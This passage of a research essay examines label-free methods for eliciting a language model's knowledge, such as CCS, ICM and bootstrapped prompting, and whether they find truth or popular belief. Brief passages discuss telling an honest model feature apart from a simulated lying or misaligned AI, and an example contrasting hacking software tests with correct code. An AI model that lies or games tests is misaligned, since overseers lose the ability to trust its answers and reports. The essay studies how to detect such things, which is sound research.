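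More constraints can single out the myth if it conflicts with many other claims. Suppose there are k separate pairs of claims like B and C, with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and that the two claims in each pair cannot both be true if A is true. The nearest coherent set of scores lowers p(A) by 0.75k/(k + 2), because lowering p(A) reduces every conflict at once.

| Separate conflicts with A | p(A) in the nearest coherent set |
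|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.28 |

Three independent conflicts are enough to bring the myth's score below 0.5. This is probably the best argument for using many laws together. A false claim has to fit with many facts, and it may be easier to lower the probe's score for the claim than to change its scores for all of those facts.

However, the same arithmetic favours the claim with more support among the probe's other scores, so it rejects a true claim when popular errors outnumber it. People once had persuasive arguments that the Earth does not rotate. They thought that if it did, a stone dropped from a tower would land far behind it, and birds and clouds would be left behind too. They were right that these things don't happen, but wrong about how motion works. If a probe tracked the opinions of that time, the nearest coherent scores would lower the score for "the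 Earth rotates" even further.

### Which misconceptions conflict with other beliefs

The Great Wall example assumes that popular belief contradicts itself. Whether it does depends partly on what the model represents. If the feature is the share of people who accept a claim, and each person is consistent, the shares satisfy every law in the table except perhaps the one on conditional probability, which requires a suitable reading of "given". A consistent person accepts at most two of the three claims about the Wall, so the shares add up to at most 2. A total of 2.75 is possible only if at least 75% of people accept all three. More generally, an average of coherent scores is coherent.

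The majority's verdicts can be inconsistent even when no individual is. Imagine that the population divides into three equal groups.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A feature that represents the majority's yes or no would score the claims 1, 1 and 1, which breaks the law. A feature that represents the share of people who say yes would score each claim two thirds and have no loss. A richer consistency test might therefore exclude one version of popular belief and accept another that leads to the same wrong answer.

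A well-read person's beliefs would also satisfy the consistency laws. Someone who knows how narrow the Great Wall is and how little the eye can see from space has probably stopped believing that the Wall is visible from there. But the same person may share other mistakes with every educated person of the time, and those mistakes would satisfy the laws if they were consistent with each other.

Consistency constraints catch a misconception more easily when it conflicts with other common beliefs. An adult who thinks swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach probably also believes that plants need light, so checking a few related claims as well would expose the conflict. The belief that fortune cookies come from China conflicts with little else that most people believe. Someone who thinks New York City is the capital of New York State will usually deny that Albany is, so the scores for the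 possible capitals still add up to 1 despite the error.

Other misconceptions belong to a small theory. People who think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may also think that it wears down the joints and that worn joints become arthritic. These claims support one another, so adding more of them to the test would make the myth look more credible. Earth-centred astronomy is a larger example. Expert errors are especially likely to belong to a consistent theory, since experts look for contradictions in their own field. This is a problem because label-free elicitation would mainly be useful on questions that only experts could attempt.

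Nobody seems to have counted how many common misconceptions would fail consistency tests. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that label-free methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong.

Hänni runs into a similar difficulty when applying the framework to preferences. A user might look for a model's utilities (how much it values different outcomes) by requiring the feature to satisfy the standard laws for gambles. But the expected value of any random quantity satisfies them too. Similarly, any coherent set of beliefs satisfies the laws of probability, whoever holds those beliefs.

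Consistency therefore does not guarantee truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) make this objection to CCS in *Still no lie detector for language models*. In their tests, as Schouten and Bloem summarise them, CCS failed in several settings to learn whether sentences were true, possibly because it had learned another feature.

### How much even negation adds

The logical law that CCS already uses seems to add little to its performance, which is a reason to doubt that such laws are a good way to find truth. The principal-component shortcut achieves about 97% of CCS's performance without a separate consistency loss. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Scott Emmons, 2023) points out that linear discriminant analysis, another standard method for separating groups, reaches 98%. The small remaining gap may have another cause, because CCS learns a constant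 that shifts the boundary between yes and no, while the other two methods always put it at zero.

The shortcut already favours opposite scores, so this comparison shows only that a special loss adds little to a method that uses the shortcut, not that negation is useless.

Methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Two methods that are each right on 70% of questions would agree on 58% of them if their errors were independent, and could agree on as few as 40%. But Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the shortcut agree more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they often find the same feature. In a later post, the same researchers add that k-means did roughly as well as CCS on Chinchilla and gave less variable results.

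Most of these comparisons use activations from the answer itself, such as "Yes" or "No". But when Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop after the answer, the shortcut was close to chance on three of their nine datasets, while CCS still did well. The table gives accuracy on Llama-2-7B, with the median of 30 runs for CCS. The last column is their variant of CCS that has an exact solution.

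| Dataset | Shortcut | CCS | Exact variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Product reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

The activations contained the right direction in all three cases, but it was the second or fourth principal component instead of the first. Schouten and Bloem think the shortcut probably selected a direction with high overall variance. Negation can therefore make a large difference when the most prominent feature does not reverse between the two halves of a pair. This is good evidence that logical laws can exclude a prominent feature that breaks them, but popular belief does not break them.

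### Tests of other laws

EleutherAI's VINC-S scores each direction by a weighted total of terms for variance, paraphrases, negation and any available labels. The user chooses the weights, and the best-scoring direction can be computed exactly. EleutherAI trained VINC-S on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, using the models from Mallen and colleagues.

They describe the experiments as largely unsuccessful. When every paraphrase had the same surrounding text, the best settings, which included variance but not negation, reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers. The shortcut, an equal mix of variance and negation, reached 0.611, and a simple probe that used labels reached 0.63. They write that the paraphrase term "might be slightly useful".

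This small benefit is not surprising, because Bob would usually make the same mistake on a paraphrased question, for example if he judges a sum by an incorrect rule about its first digit. The test is also imperfect, since the researchers took activations from a text position that the models had not seen during fine-tuning. They think paraphrases may become more useful with more capable models, although they cite earlier work in which this kind of consistency did not help strong models learn from weaker ones.

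Schouten and Bloem provide a more encouraging example of what an additional law could do. They used four statements about each city, placing it in the right or wrong country, with or without "not". Their method found three directions, which separated true statements from false ones, right countries from wrong ones, and statements with "not" from those without. These features respond differently to changes in the statement. For example, adding "not" changes whether the statement is true but not whether it names the right country.

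| Feature | Reverses when "not" is added | Reverses when the country changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the country is the right one | No | Yes |
| Whether the statement contains "not" | Yes | No |
| Whether most people would accept the statement | Yes | Yes |

The last row is inferred from the definition of popular belief, not measured. The inference assumes that people place each city in one of the two countries. Requiring a feature to reverse under both changes would exclude the second and third features in the table, each of which would meet only one requirement. Popular belief would still meet both, even for a city that most people place in the wrong country.

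Any constraint that links simple and compound statements also requires the model to represent their truth in a similar way. If "A" and "A and B" used unrelated directions, a linear probe could not score both correctly, and comparing its scores under the conjunction rule would not be useful. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether truth directions stay consistent under logical transformations. Canavan and colleagues cite it as evidence that supervised truth probes carry over from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions. This is encouraging, but because those probes were trained on labels, it doesn't show that the constraints would lead a probe to the same direction without labels.

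### Whether the model's own knowledge obeys the laws

Stricter consistency constraints could also exclude the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable system would have fully coherent probabilities, because calculating them is extremely demanding. A model might know many individual facts without having worked out everything that follows from them.

A coherent falsehood can then have a lower loss than a slightly noisy version of the truth. Take a large number of triads like the one about the Wall, each with two true claims and one false one. A truth probe that makes independent errors on 5% of claims will accept all three claims in

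0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5%

of the triads, and pay a penalty each time. A probe that follows a consistent but mistaken theory never accepts all three and pays nothing.

Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If so, high incoherence could mean either that the model has no settled belief about a subject or that the probes have found the wrong rules. A user without labels would have trouble telling which.

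Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) also give a philosophical reason not to assume that base models are coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, they argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of a base model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. A false but simple picture of the world could help the model predict text well. They therefore think that a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs to which the rules of coherence apply, but that training that rewards truthful answers could give it some. The information in a base model may still happen to be coherent, but its training provides no direct reason to expect this.

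Farquhar and colleagues are more than 95% confident that CCS will not be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, but only about 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of label-free consistency methods. They would be more optimistic if someone found a loss whose logical structure gave a strong reason to expect it to identify the model's own knowledge. None of the laws in the table meets that standard, since a well-informed but mistaken person could obey them all.

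The experimental evidence is still thin. Hänni's post proposes new experiments that the team had not yet run, and Hess and Levine illustrate their measure by predicting hidden letters. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods against several distractors in 2026, but say they did not study more sophisticated consistency properties. A direct test would train otherwise identical probes with and without the extra laws, then compare them on misconceptions alone. It would also need to score misconceptions that contradict other common beliefs separately from those that fit with them, because the extra laws could improve the average by correcting only the first kind, such as the Great Wall myth.

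## Searching for the most coherent set of labels

Simple rules of logic leave too many labels undecided, so Wen and colleagues rely mainly on the model's own predictions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), tries different labels for a set of claims and searches for the combination in which the model can best predict each label from all the others. They expect these labels to express the concept the user wants. They argue that a base model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that labels that all follow from one another should reflect one such concept.

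ICM uses the model's output probabilities, so it needs no probe. Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy simple logical rules, and they propose predictability as the solution. Popular belief is hard to exclude this way, because what most people think is also a single concept that a model has probably learned well.

### The score

Let D be a set of claims x₁, …, xₙ with proposed labels y₁, …, yₙ, each "True" or "False". Its score is

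U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P(D) is mutual predictability, or how well the model predicts each label when shown all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other claims and their labels).

To calculate one term, ICM puts the other labelled claims in the prompt as examples, adds claim xᵢ and the words "I think this Claim is", and records the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The term is the log of this probability, so it is negative, or zero if the model is certain of yᵢ.

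I(D) counts the labels that contradict each other under a few deliberately simple rules. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. These rules are meant to exclude useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label. Such a set can have a high P(D), because a hundred examples marked "True" make the next "True" easy to predict.

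The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. At 50, the published formula gives contradictions little weight. It counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so removing a pair adds 2 to the score, the same as raising P(D) by 0.04. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

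In one of the paper's examples, two opposing claims compare lying and honesty by which is more harmless, and two more do the same for hacking software tests and writing correct code. The rules allow both a labelling that favours honesty and correct code and its exact opposite. The first scores higher because the model has learned what "harmless" means. This gives ICM an advantage over CCS and the principal-component shortcut, which find a direction but not which end means "true". It also means that the wording of the prompt affects which concept the search finds.

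### The search

A set of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Pick a few claims, usually eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one are much more likely to come up.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the current labels.
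4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by Δ, accept the set anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step but only about 6% at the hundredth. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search recover from early mistakes before it settles on a set of labels. The user can then put the final labels in a prompt as examples or fine-tune the model on them.

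The random start seems to be a limited risk. When Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were all wrong, using TruthfulQA and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell moderately but the search did not fail. However, the search often got stuck when it started with random labels on every claim.

### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: judging whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct (GSM8K), judging whether an answer to a question is true (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that learned from each kind of label, with CCS for comparison.

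| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per item. Even with its best layer and the better of its two readings, CCS scores 10 to 28 percentage points below ICM.

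The Alpaca results don't show whether the method can tell what a model knows from what is commonly believed. The test labels are majority votes among four people, so the popular answer is correct by definition.

The gender task is more informative, because ICM was right on 80% of the test pairs and the five human annotators on only 60%. ICM evidently did more than reproduce what people would say. However, the annotators were right on 53.8% of the pairs they labelled for training, which is close to guessing, so they may have had no shared belief for the search to find. With a real misconception, most people give the same wrong answer, and that answer could be very easy to predict.

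Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses without human judgements and trained a reward model on these labels to score responses. They then trained the assistant to earn high scores. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on production-grade human labels. The two performed equally well on average, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

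*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. With the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than the unsupervised one. Another reward model judged the final assistants, so the comparison measures which responses that model scored higher, not which were true.

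This result also comes from a different version of ICM. Production examples are too long to fit many into one prompt, so this version splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part, and relabels the part left out. It repairs contradictions by keeping the model's most confident label in each group, and it has no step that accepts or rejects a label according to U(D). The result is therefore evidence for repeated relabelling with consistency repair, but weaker evidence about the search itself.

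### A private taste for poems about the sun

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

They explain that the preference is not salient, since the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. That seems right, but "the poem with the word 'sun' wins" is also a very simple rule, and after a hundred examples a model could probably predict the next one with confidence. The labelling the user wanted might therefore have had quite a high score, even though the search never found it. Each step gives a claim the label to which the model already assigns the higher probability, so the search tends to move towards labels that were probable under the model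 from the start.

The same could happen with truth. If nobody has written down the right answer to a hard question, the model may be able to work it out but not expect a labeller to give it.

### When popularity is easier to predict

Nothing in the formula refers to the facts, so a false labelling scores higher than the true one whenever the model can predict it better. Suppose the data contain two answers to each of two questions.

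| Claim | True labels | Popular labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis | False | True |
| Cracking your knuckles a lot does nothing in particular | True | False |
| New York City is the capital of New York State | False | True |
| Albany is the capital of New York State | True | False |

Imagine that the model predicts each true label with probability 0.85 when it sees the other three, and each popular label with probability 0.90. Then

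P(true labels) = 4 log 0.85 ≈ −0.65

P(popular labels) = 4 log 0.90 ≈ −0.42.

Neither column marks two answers to the same question as true, so I(D) is zero for both. With α = 50, the popularity column scores higher, at about −21.1 compared with −32.5 for the other column.

These probabilities are invented, and the real ones could favour truth. A labeller who knows that Albany is the capital probably also knows the truth about knuckles, so each true label makes the others more likely. But a labeller who gets the capital wrong is also more likely to believe the myth. In effect, ICM compares how predictable the two labellers are. On a dataset where truth and popular belief mostly agree, the first few labels would be weak evidence of which labeller wrote them, and the model's default answer could decide how the first disputed claims are labelled.

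The search could then have trouble leaving a wrong set of labels. Suppose it has reached the popular labels and corrects the two claims about New York. The labels are now right about the capital but still wrong about the knuckle myth, and the model might predict each of these mixed labels with a probability of only 0.6. The score would fall by about 81. Even at the highest temperature, the chance of accepting this change is about 3 in 10,000, although one more correction would lead to the true labels. The successful runs from all-wrong starting labels suggest that real searches can leave wrong labels more easily than this, at least on TruthfulQA.

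In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider a similar worry that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so most coherent falsehoods conflict with that knowledge and get low scores.

Their own definition of coherence fits this reply better than ICM's score does. Under their definition, the model predicts each label from the ones before it, while under ICM's it predicts each label from all the others. A conspiracy theorist's first answer might have a probability of 0.01, with each of the other answers 99% predictable once the model has seen one. For comparison, the first true label might have a probability of 0.5, with the others still at 0.85.

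| Measure | True labels | Conspiracy labels |
|---|---|---|
| ICM's P(D), 4 claims | −0.65 | −0.04 |
| In sequence, 4 claims | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| In sequence, 1,000 claims | −163 | −15 |

ICM's P(D) includes no penalty for how improbable the whole pattern was to begin with, so the conspiracy gets the best score. Predicting the labels in sequence does include that penalty, but only once, so it becomes insignificant in a large dataset. Qiu and colleagues give a related warning that too many unlabelled questions can overwhelm the knowledge a model gained from training.

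The reply is also weaker for popular beliefs than for conspiracy theories, because a conspiracy theory contradicts most of a model's training text, whereas a common misconception may appear there many times without correction. The main theorem has the same limitation. It supports starting from a pretrained model because such a model approximates the process that produced the data, and it defines an accurate answer as one that agrees with that process. If people wrote the data, accuracy in this sense includes agreeing with their mistakes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the model's knowledge is enough to determine a single best answer.

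Qiu and colleagues do offer some evidence that coherence can expose falsehoods. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But when they measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. A dishonest solution has to avoid some true statements, which may make it fit badly with work on similar problems. A shared misconception doesn't have this problem, especially if other common beliefs support it.

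### Known myths on TruthfulQA

ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA counts against the simplest version of the popularity confound, in which ICM marks popular answers as true and correct ones as false. The benchmark consists of questions that people often get wrong, so ICM would have scored very badly if it had labeled answers that way.

But the model may have sorted the claims by whether informed people call them myths, rather than by whether they are true. It could have learned to do this from articles, encyclopaedias and quizzes, which discuss many of these misconceptions as misconceptions. The two ways of sorting would give nearly the same labels on TruthfulQA, but different labels for some claims outside it.

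| Kind of claim | True? | Widely known as a myth? | Label from a "known myth" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | Yes | No | True |
| Famous misconception | No | Yes | False |
| Error that nobody has exposed | No | No | True |
| Fact that experts dismiss as a myth | Yes | Yes | False |

The detector is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. TruthfulQA contains mostly claims of the first two kinds, because the people who wrote its questions had to know the right answers. Label-free elicitation would be most useful for the last two kinds.

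One run of a similar method produced groups that closely fit this description. A forum commenter replicating the work periodically asked the system to explain how it was labelling TruthfulQA. It described one group as factually correct, scientifically supported or carefully qualified statements, and the other as myths, misconceptions and oversimplifications. It put the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach in the second group, and the claim that they pass through you in the first.

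This is only an anecdote, and a model's explanation of its labels may not describe what produced them. But careful qualification is a matter of style, and a carefully qualified claim can still be wrong. A fairer test would need misconceptions that nothing in the model's training text corrected, with answers that researchers established later.

### Answers leaking through the consistency rule

The TruthfulQA score may also have benefited from the correct labels. In a LessWrong post of January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out that the consistency check for this dataset requires two answers to a question to have the same label if both are right or both are wrong, and different labels if only one is right. This is stronger than requiring that two different answers not both be labelled true, and it relies on the answer key to determine which answers belong together.

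Their example is a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. Several of the proposed answers are wrong, and the rule requires them all to have the same label. If the model recognises one as obviously wrong, it may label the others correctly too. Labelling them all true would also be contradictory, so the model is likely to prefer labelling them all false.

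The gain could be large. If a model judged each of five such answers correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote would label the whole group correctly 84% of the time, without any improvement in the model's separate judgments about each city.

However, the leak probably does not explain most of the result. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. The rule was much more important on Alpaca, where removing it made the search almost always give every claim the same label.

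### Simple bootstrapping

Shrivastava and colleagues also asked whether ICM needs its elaborate search. They compared it with cheaper procedures on the same four datasets.

The method that needs the least compute puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of a prompt with correct labels. The model already had a usable idea of which response was better and apparently needed only to see the format. Alpaca is therefore a poor test of what a coherent set of labels adds. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% accuracy, compared with 68% for correct ones.

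Bootstrapped prompting is meant to close this gap. The model first labels the data zero-shot, then labels it again with eight of those answers in the prompt as examples. In the main version, 128 of the new labels then serve as examples in the final prompt. Another variation also fixes contradictions after each round. If two answers to the same problem are both labeled true, only the more confident one keeps that label.

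These methods came close to ICM on several datasets. Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers with the contradictions removed was almost as good as fine-tuning on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. On the gender task, bootstrapping with consistency repair did as well as a prompt with correct labels.

Most likely, a coherent set of labels still helps, but a user can often get one without ICM's search. Wen and colleagues found that the model learned much better from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. Bootstrapping can have the same benefit, since it also predicts each label from other labels. Qiu and colleagues show that under certain assumptions, a simple form of bootstrapping approximates their version of coherence optimisation.

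The good results also need several qualifications. The prompts in the ICM code ended in a stray space, which made the Llama models predict a number next and may have lowered the published scores. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 65% for Wen and colleagues, which left less room for any method to improve. The training sets were also small. Fine-tuning on more than ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy on GSM8K and Alpaca by about 10 percentage points. The simple methods gained less from the larger training sets, and in most cases gained nothing or fell to nearly chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

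Bootstrapped prompting has no special protection against popular belief either. Its first labels are zero-shot answers, which tend to repeat whatever is likely in text. Canavan and colleagues found that no method they tried, including bootstrapped prompting, worked reliably when another feature was more salient than truth.

### Runs that did not reproduce

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to repeat two of ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%.

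Stopping at the peak would have given much better labels, but a user has no correct answers to identify the peak. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar drop with their own algorithm on GSM8K, where accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run and 35.6% in the last. They suggest that a search can overoptimise, making the labels more coherent at the expense of other things the user wants.

Shrivastava and colleagues report only one reply from the ICM team, which confirmed that both teams had used the same settings. This rules out different settings as the explanation but leaves the difference in results unexplained. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Fabien Roger co-wrote both the post and the revised ICM paper, so the dispute is not entirely between rival groups.

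Other runs of ICM have worked. One of the original authors reproduced the findings on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. Two later studies, on public opinion and moral judgements, also obtained good labels, although the first shares an author, Shi Feng, with the ICM paper. In the opinion study, the researchers repeated the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels. This needs no correct answers and may have protected them from the worst runs, which make a single run hard to trust.

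The search is difficult to run repeatedly because it takes so much computation. Each time it tries to add a label, it recalculates P(D), which takes one pass through the model for every claim already labelled. Labelling n claims therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes, or 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

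### Opinions and moral judgements

ICM can also recover answers that have nothing to do with truth. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used it to infer how different groups answer survey questions, by naming a country or an American political affiliation in the prompt. Given the resulting labels as examples, a chat model predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. For political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

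The same search on the same model can therefore produce the opinions of Democrats or Republicans, depending on which group the prompt names. When the prompt asks only whether a claim is true, the labels must still follow someone's standard of truth, and we can't tell whose from the score.

For Nigeria, ICM found labels that were coherent but inaccurate. Mahbub and colleagues replaced four of them with real survey answers, choosing the questions on which the model was least certain, and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points, while the coherence score fell. They think the training text may represent some populations poorly. Coherence was still a useful guide when they compared this way of choosing questions with two others. In each of three countries, the method that ended with the most coherent labels also had the highest accuracy.

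Moral questions may have no agreed truth for a coherent labelling to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. The labels were at least 81% accurate for each of the four models they tested. But accuracy meant agreement with the crowd, and Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of people's views, not as a standard of right and wrong. ICM therefore recovered common moral opinion. That is a success if the user wants to know what people approve of, but a user who thinks the crowd could be wrong still faces the popularity confound.

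Another test used 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups. Base models gave the wrong answer to about 12% of the statements about the world as it is, and ICM to about 4%. The statements include claims that a group's members are "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", and the test counts agreement as a failure. But this claim is a reasonable description of the situation of people from North Korea, one of the groups, so some of ICM's improvement may come from giving the approved answer instead of the true one.

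## Does the model have beliefs apart from those it simulates?

Label-free methods are most useful if the model contains a view of the facts that doesn't depend on who is speaking. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some expect to find that view among a handful of candidates, while others expect hundreds. Some philosophers doubt that a base model has any beliefs.

### The case for a short list

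Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, made the optimistic case in December 2022. He expected a model to represent only a few "truth-like" features consistently, meaning features that obey logical rules the way truth does. On a random question, it might help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so. Representing whether Bill Gates would think so would help little, unless the prompt asked about him.

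If the list of such features is short, a user could write it out by using CCS to find one feature with a low loss, then another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Choosing between the candidates would then take only a few bits of information, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, but he thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

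He hoped to get those bits without labels. Suppose the list contains only two features, "what a human would say" and what the model itself takes to be true. The user asks questions so hard that only a superhuman model could answer them. The first feature should give scores near 0.5, because people don't know the answers, while the second should give scores near 0 or 1.

A third candidate might be what a misaligned AI would say. The user could see where this candidate and the honest one disagree, but not know which is which. Burns sketched a rough way to tell them apart. He guessed that a model simulating a liar would have to keep track of the lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones.

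The plan requires the model to represent the truth even where no human knows it. Burns imagined a prompt full of very hard questions with correct answers. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers if it can work them out, and representing whether the text so far is true would help it do so. He was about 75–80% confident that future models would represent truth in this way or that developers could easily make them do so, mostly because of the second possibility.

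He guessed that the truth-like features in the models of 2022 corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true, "and that's it". If so, the success of CCS on those models couldn't show that it finds truth rather than popular belief, because the models had no separate truth feature to find.

Later models do contain some information that people lack, as the blog-post task showed, but people had no confident shared answer to that task.

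### Why the list might be long

Farquhar and colleagues reject the idea of a short list, because representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a model predict internet text. They think famous people's beliefs are worth representing too, so a feature for Bill Gates's beliefs might be useful after all.

Huben, another early critic, also expected a model that is good at role-play to capture much of the diversity of human opinion. He thought it might have hundreds of truth-like features, including an anarcho-syndicalist one and a "banal-liberal" one. These features would conflict in complicated ways, and the majority might not be right. He accepted that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the other features, but wanted an experiment to confirm it.

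I think the number of candidates matters less than whether we can choose between them. Ten tests that each eliminated half the remaining candidates would reduce 1,024 to one. But consistency checks eliminate no coherent candidate, and ordinary questions with known answers eliminate few.

Errors also make the list hard to compile. Huben pointed out that CCS was wrong about 29% of the time. If two probes tracked exactly the same feature but made independent errors at that rate, they would disagree on

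2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 41%

of questions. In the earlier example, truth and popular belief disagree on only 10%. A user who found two probes that often disagreed would have trouble telling whether they tracked two features or the same one badly.

A commenter on Burns's post questioned the test based on confidence. People are often confident when they are wrong, especially if they think they have all the relevant facts, so a simulated human could be just as confident as the model where the two disagree. Burns replied that the user can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work.

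Burns's reply seems right if there are only two candidates. The user needs to know only that people have no opinion on the chosen questions, not what the answers are, and can then apply the more confident probe to knuckle cracking. With more candidates, the test selects for confidence rather than knowledge. Astrologers have firm opinions about many things on which most people have none, so a feature for what astrologers believe could pass the test.

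Another commenter was less worried about rival features if the model represents truth very simply. A linear probe for truth would be much simpler than a calculation designed to produce answers that look true, and stricter consistency checks could exclude anything in between. But the commenter was less sure that a model would represent truth so simply on subjects it understands and people don't. The argument also does little to rule out popular belief, which could be just as simple to represent.

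### Whether a base model believes anything

All these proposals assume that one of the candidates is the model's own belief. But a base model may have no beliefs if, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, its internal states serve only to predict text. They compare a model's information to animal tracks in snow, which can teach a person about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing about it.

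A model could have an accurate internal picture of the world and still have no beliefs, because not every representation is a belief. For example, a person who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant is not making the mistake they would make by falsely believing it.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model could gain beliefs by being connected to a camera, trained on text deliberately chosen to be true, or rewarded for truthful answers. But they also raise the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to truth. If a chat model acquires beliefs this way, they could include common misconceptions.

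They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. The user asks whether the claim is the case and compares the probability of all the ways to agree with the probability of all the ways to disagree:

credence = agree ÷ (agree + disagree).

If the model assigns 30% probability to agreeing, 10% to disagreeing and the rest to evasive answers, its credence is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. By this measure, a model that would agree with a common misconception believes it, whatever a probe detects in its activations. Label-free elicitation would then have no hidden belief to recover, although there could still be hidden information.

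Farquhar and colleagues set the philosophical debate aside. They want access to whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful. This seems like the right approach for a user who only wants correct answers, because that information is useful even if the model has no beliefs. But if a base model has no beliefs of its own, there is less reason to expect its most accurate information to form a single coherent feature, or to be more prominent than the beliefs of the characters it simulates.

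### What the different views predict

These positions suggest different experimental results, although their proponents didn't set them out in this form. The last row is a stronger claim than Hofweber and colleagues make, since information can be stable without being a belief.

| View | Accurate probes that track different things | Answers on misconceptions | Effect of changing the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
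| A few truth-like features | A handful | Fall into a few groups | The probe for the model's own belief is unaffected |
| Many coherent sets of beliefs | Perhaps hundreds | Differ in many ways | Many probes are unaffected, including some wrong ones |
| Only the current speaker's beliefs | None that lasts across speakers | Follow the speaker | Answers change |

### Twenty probes or one

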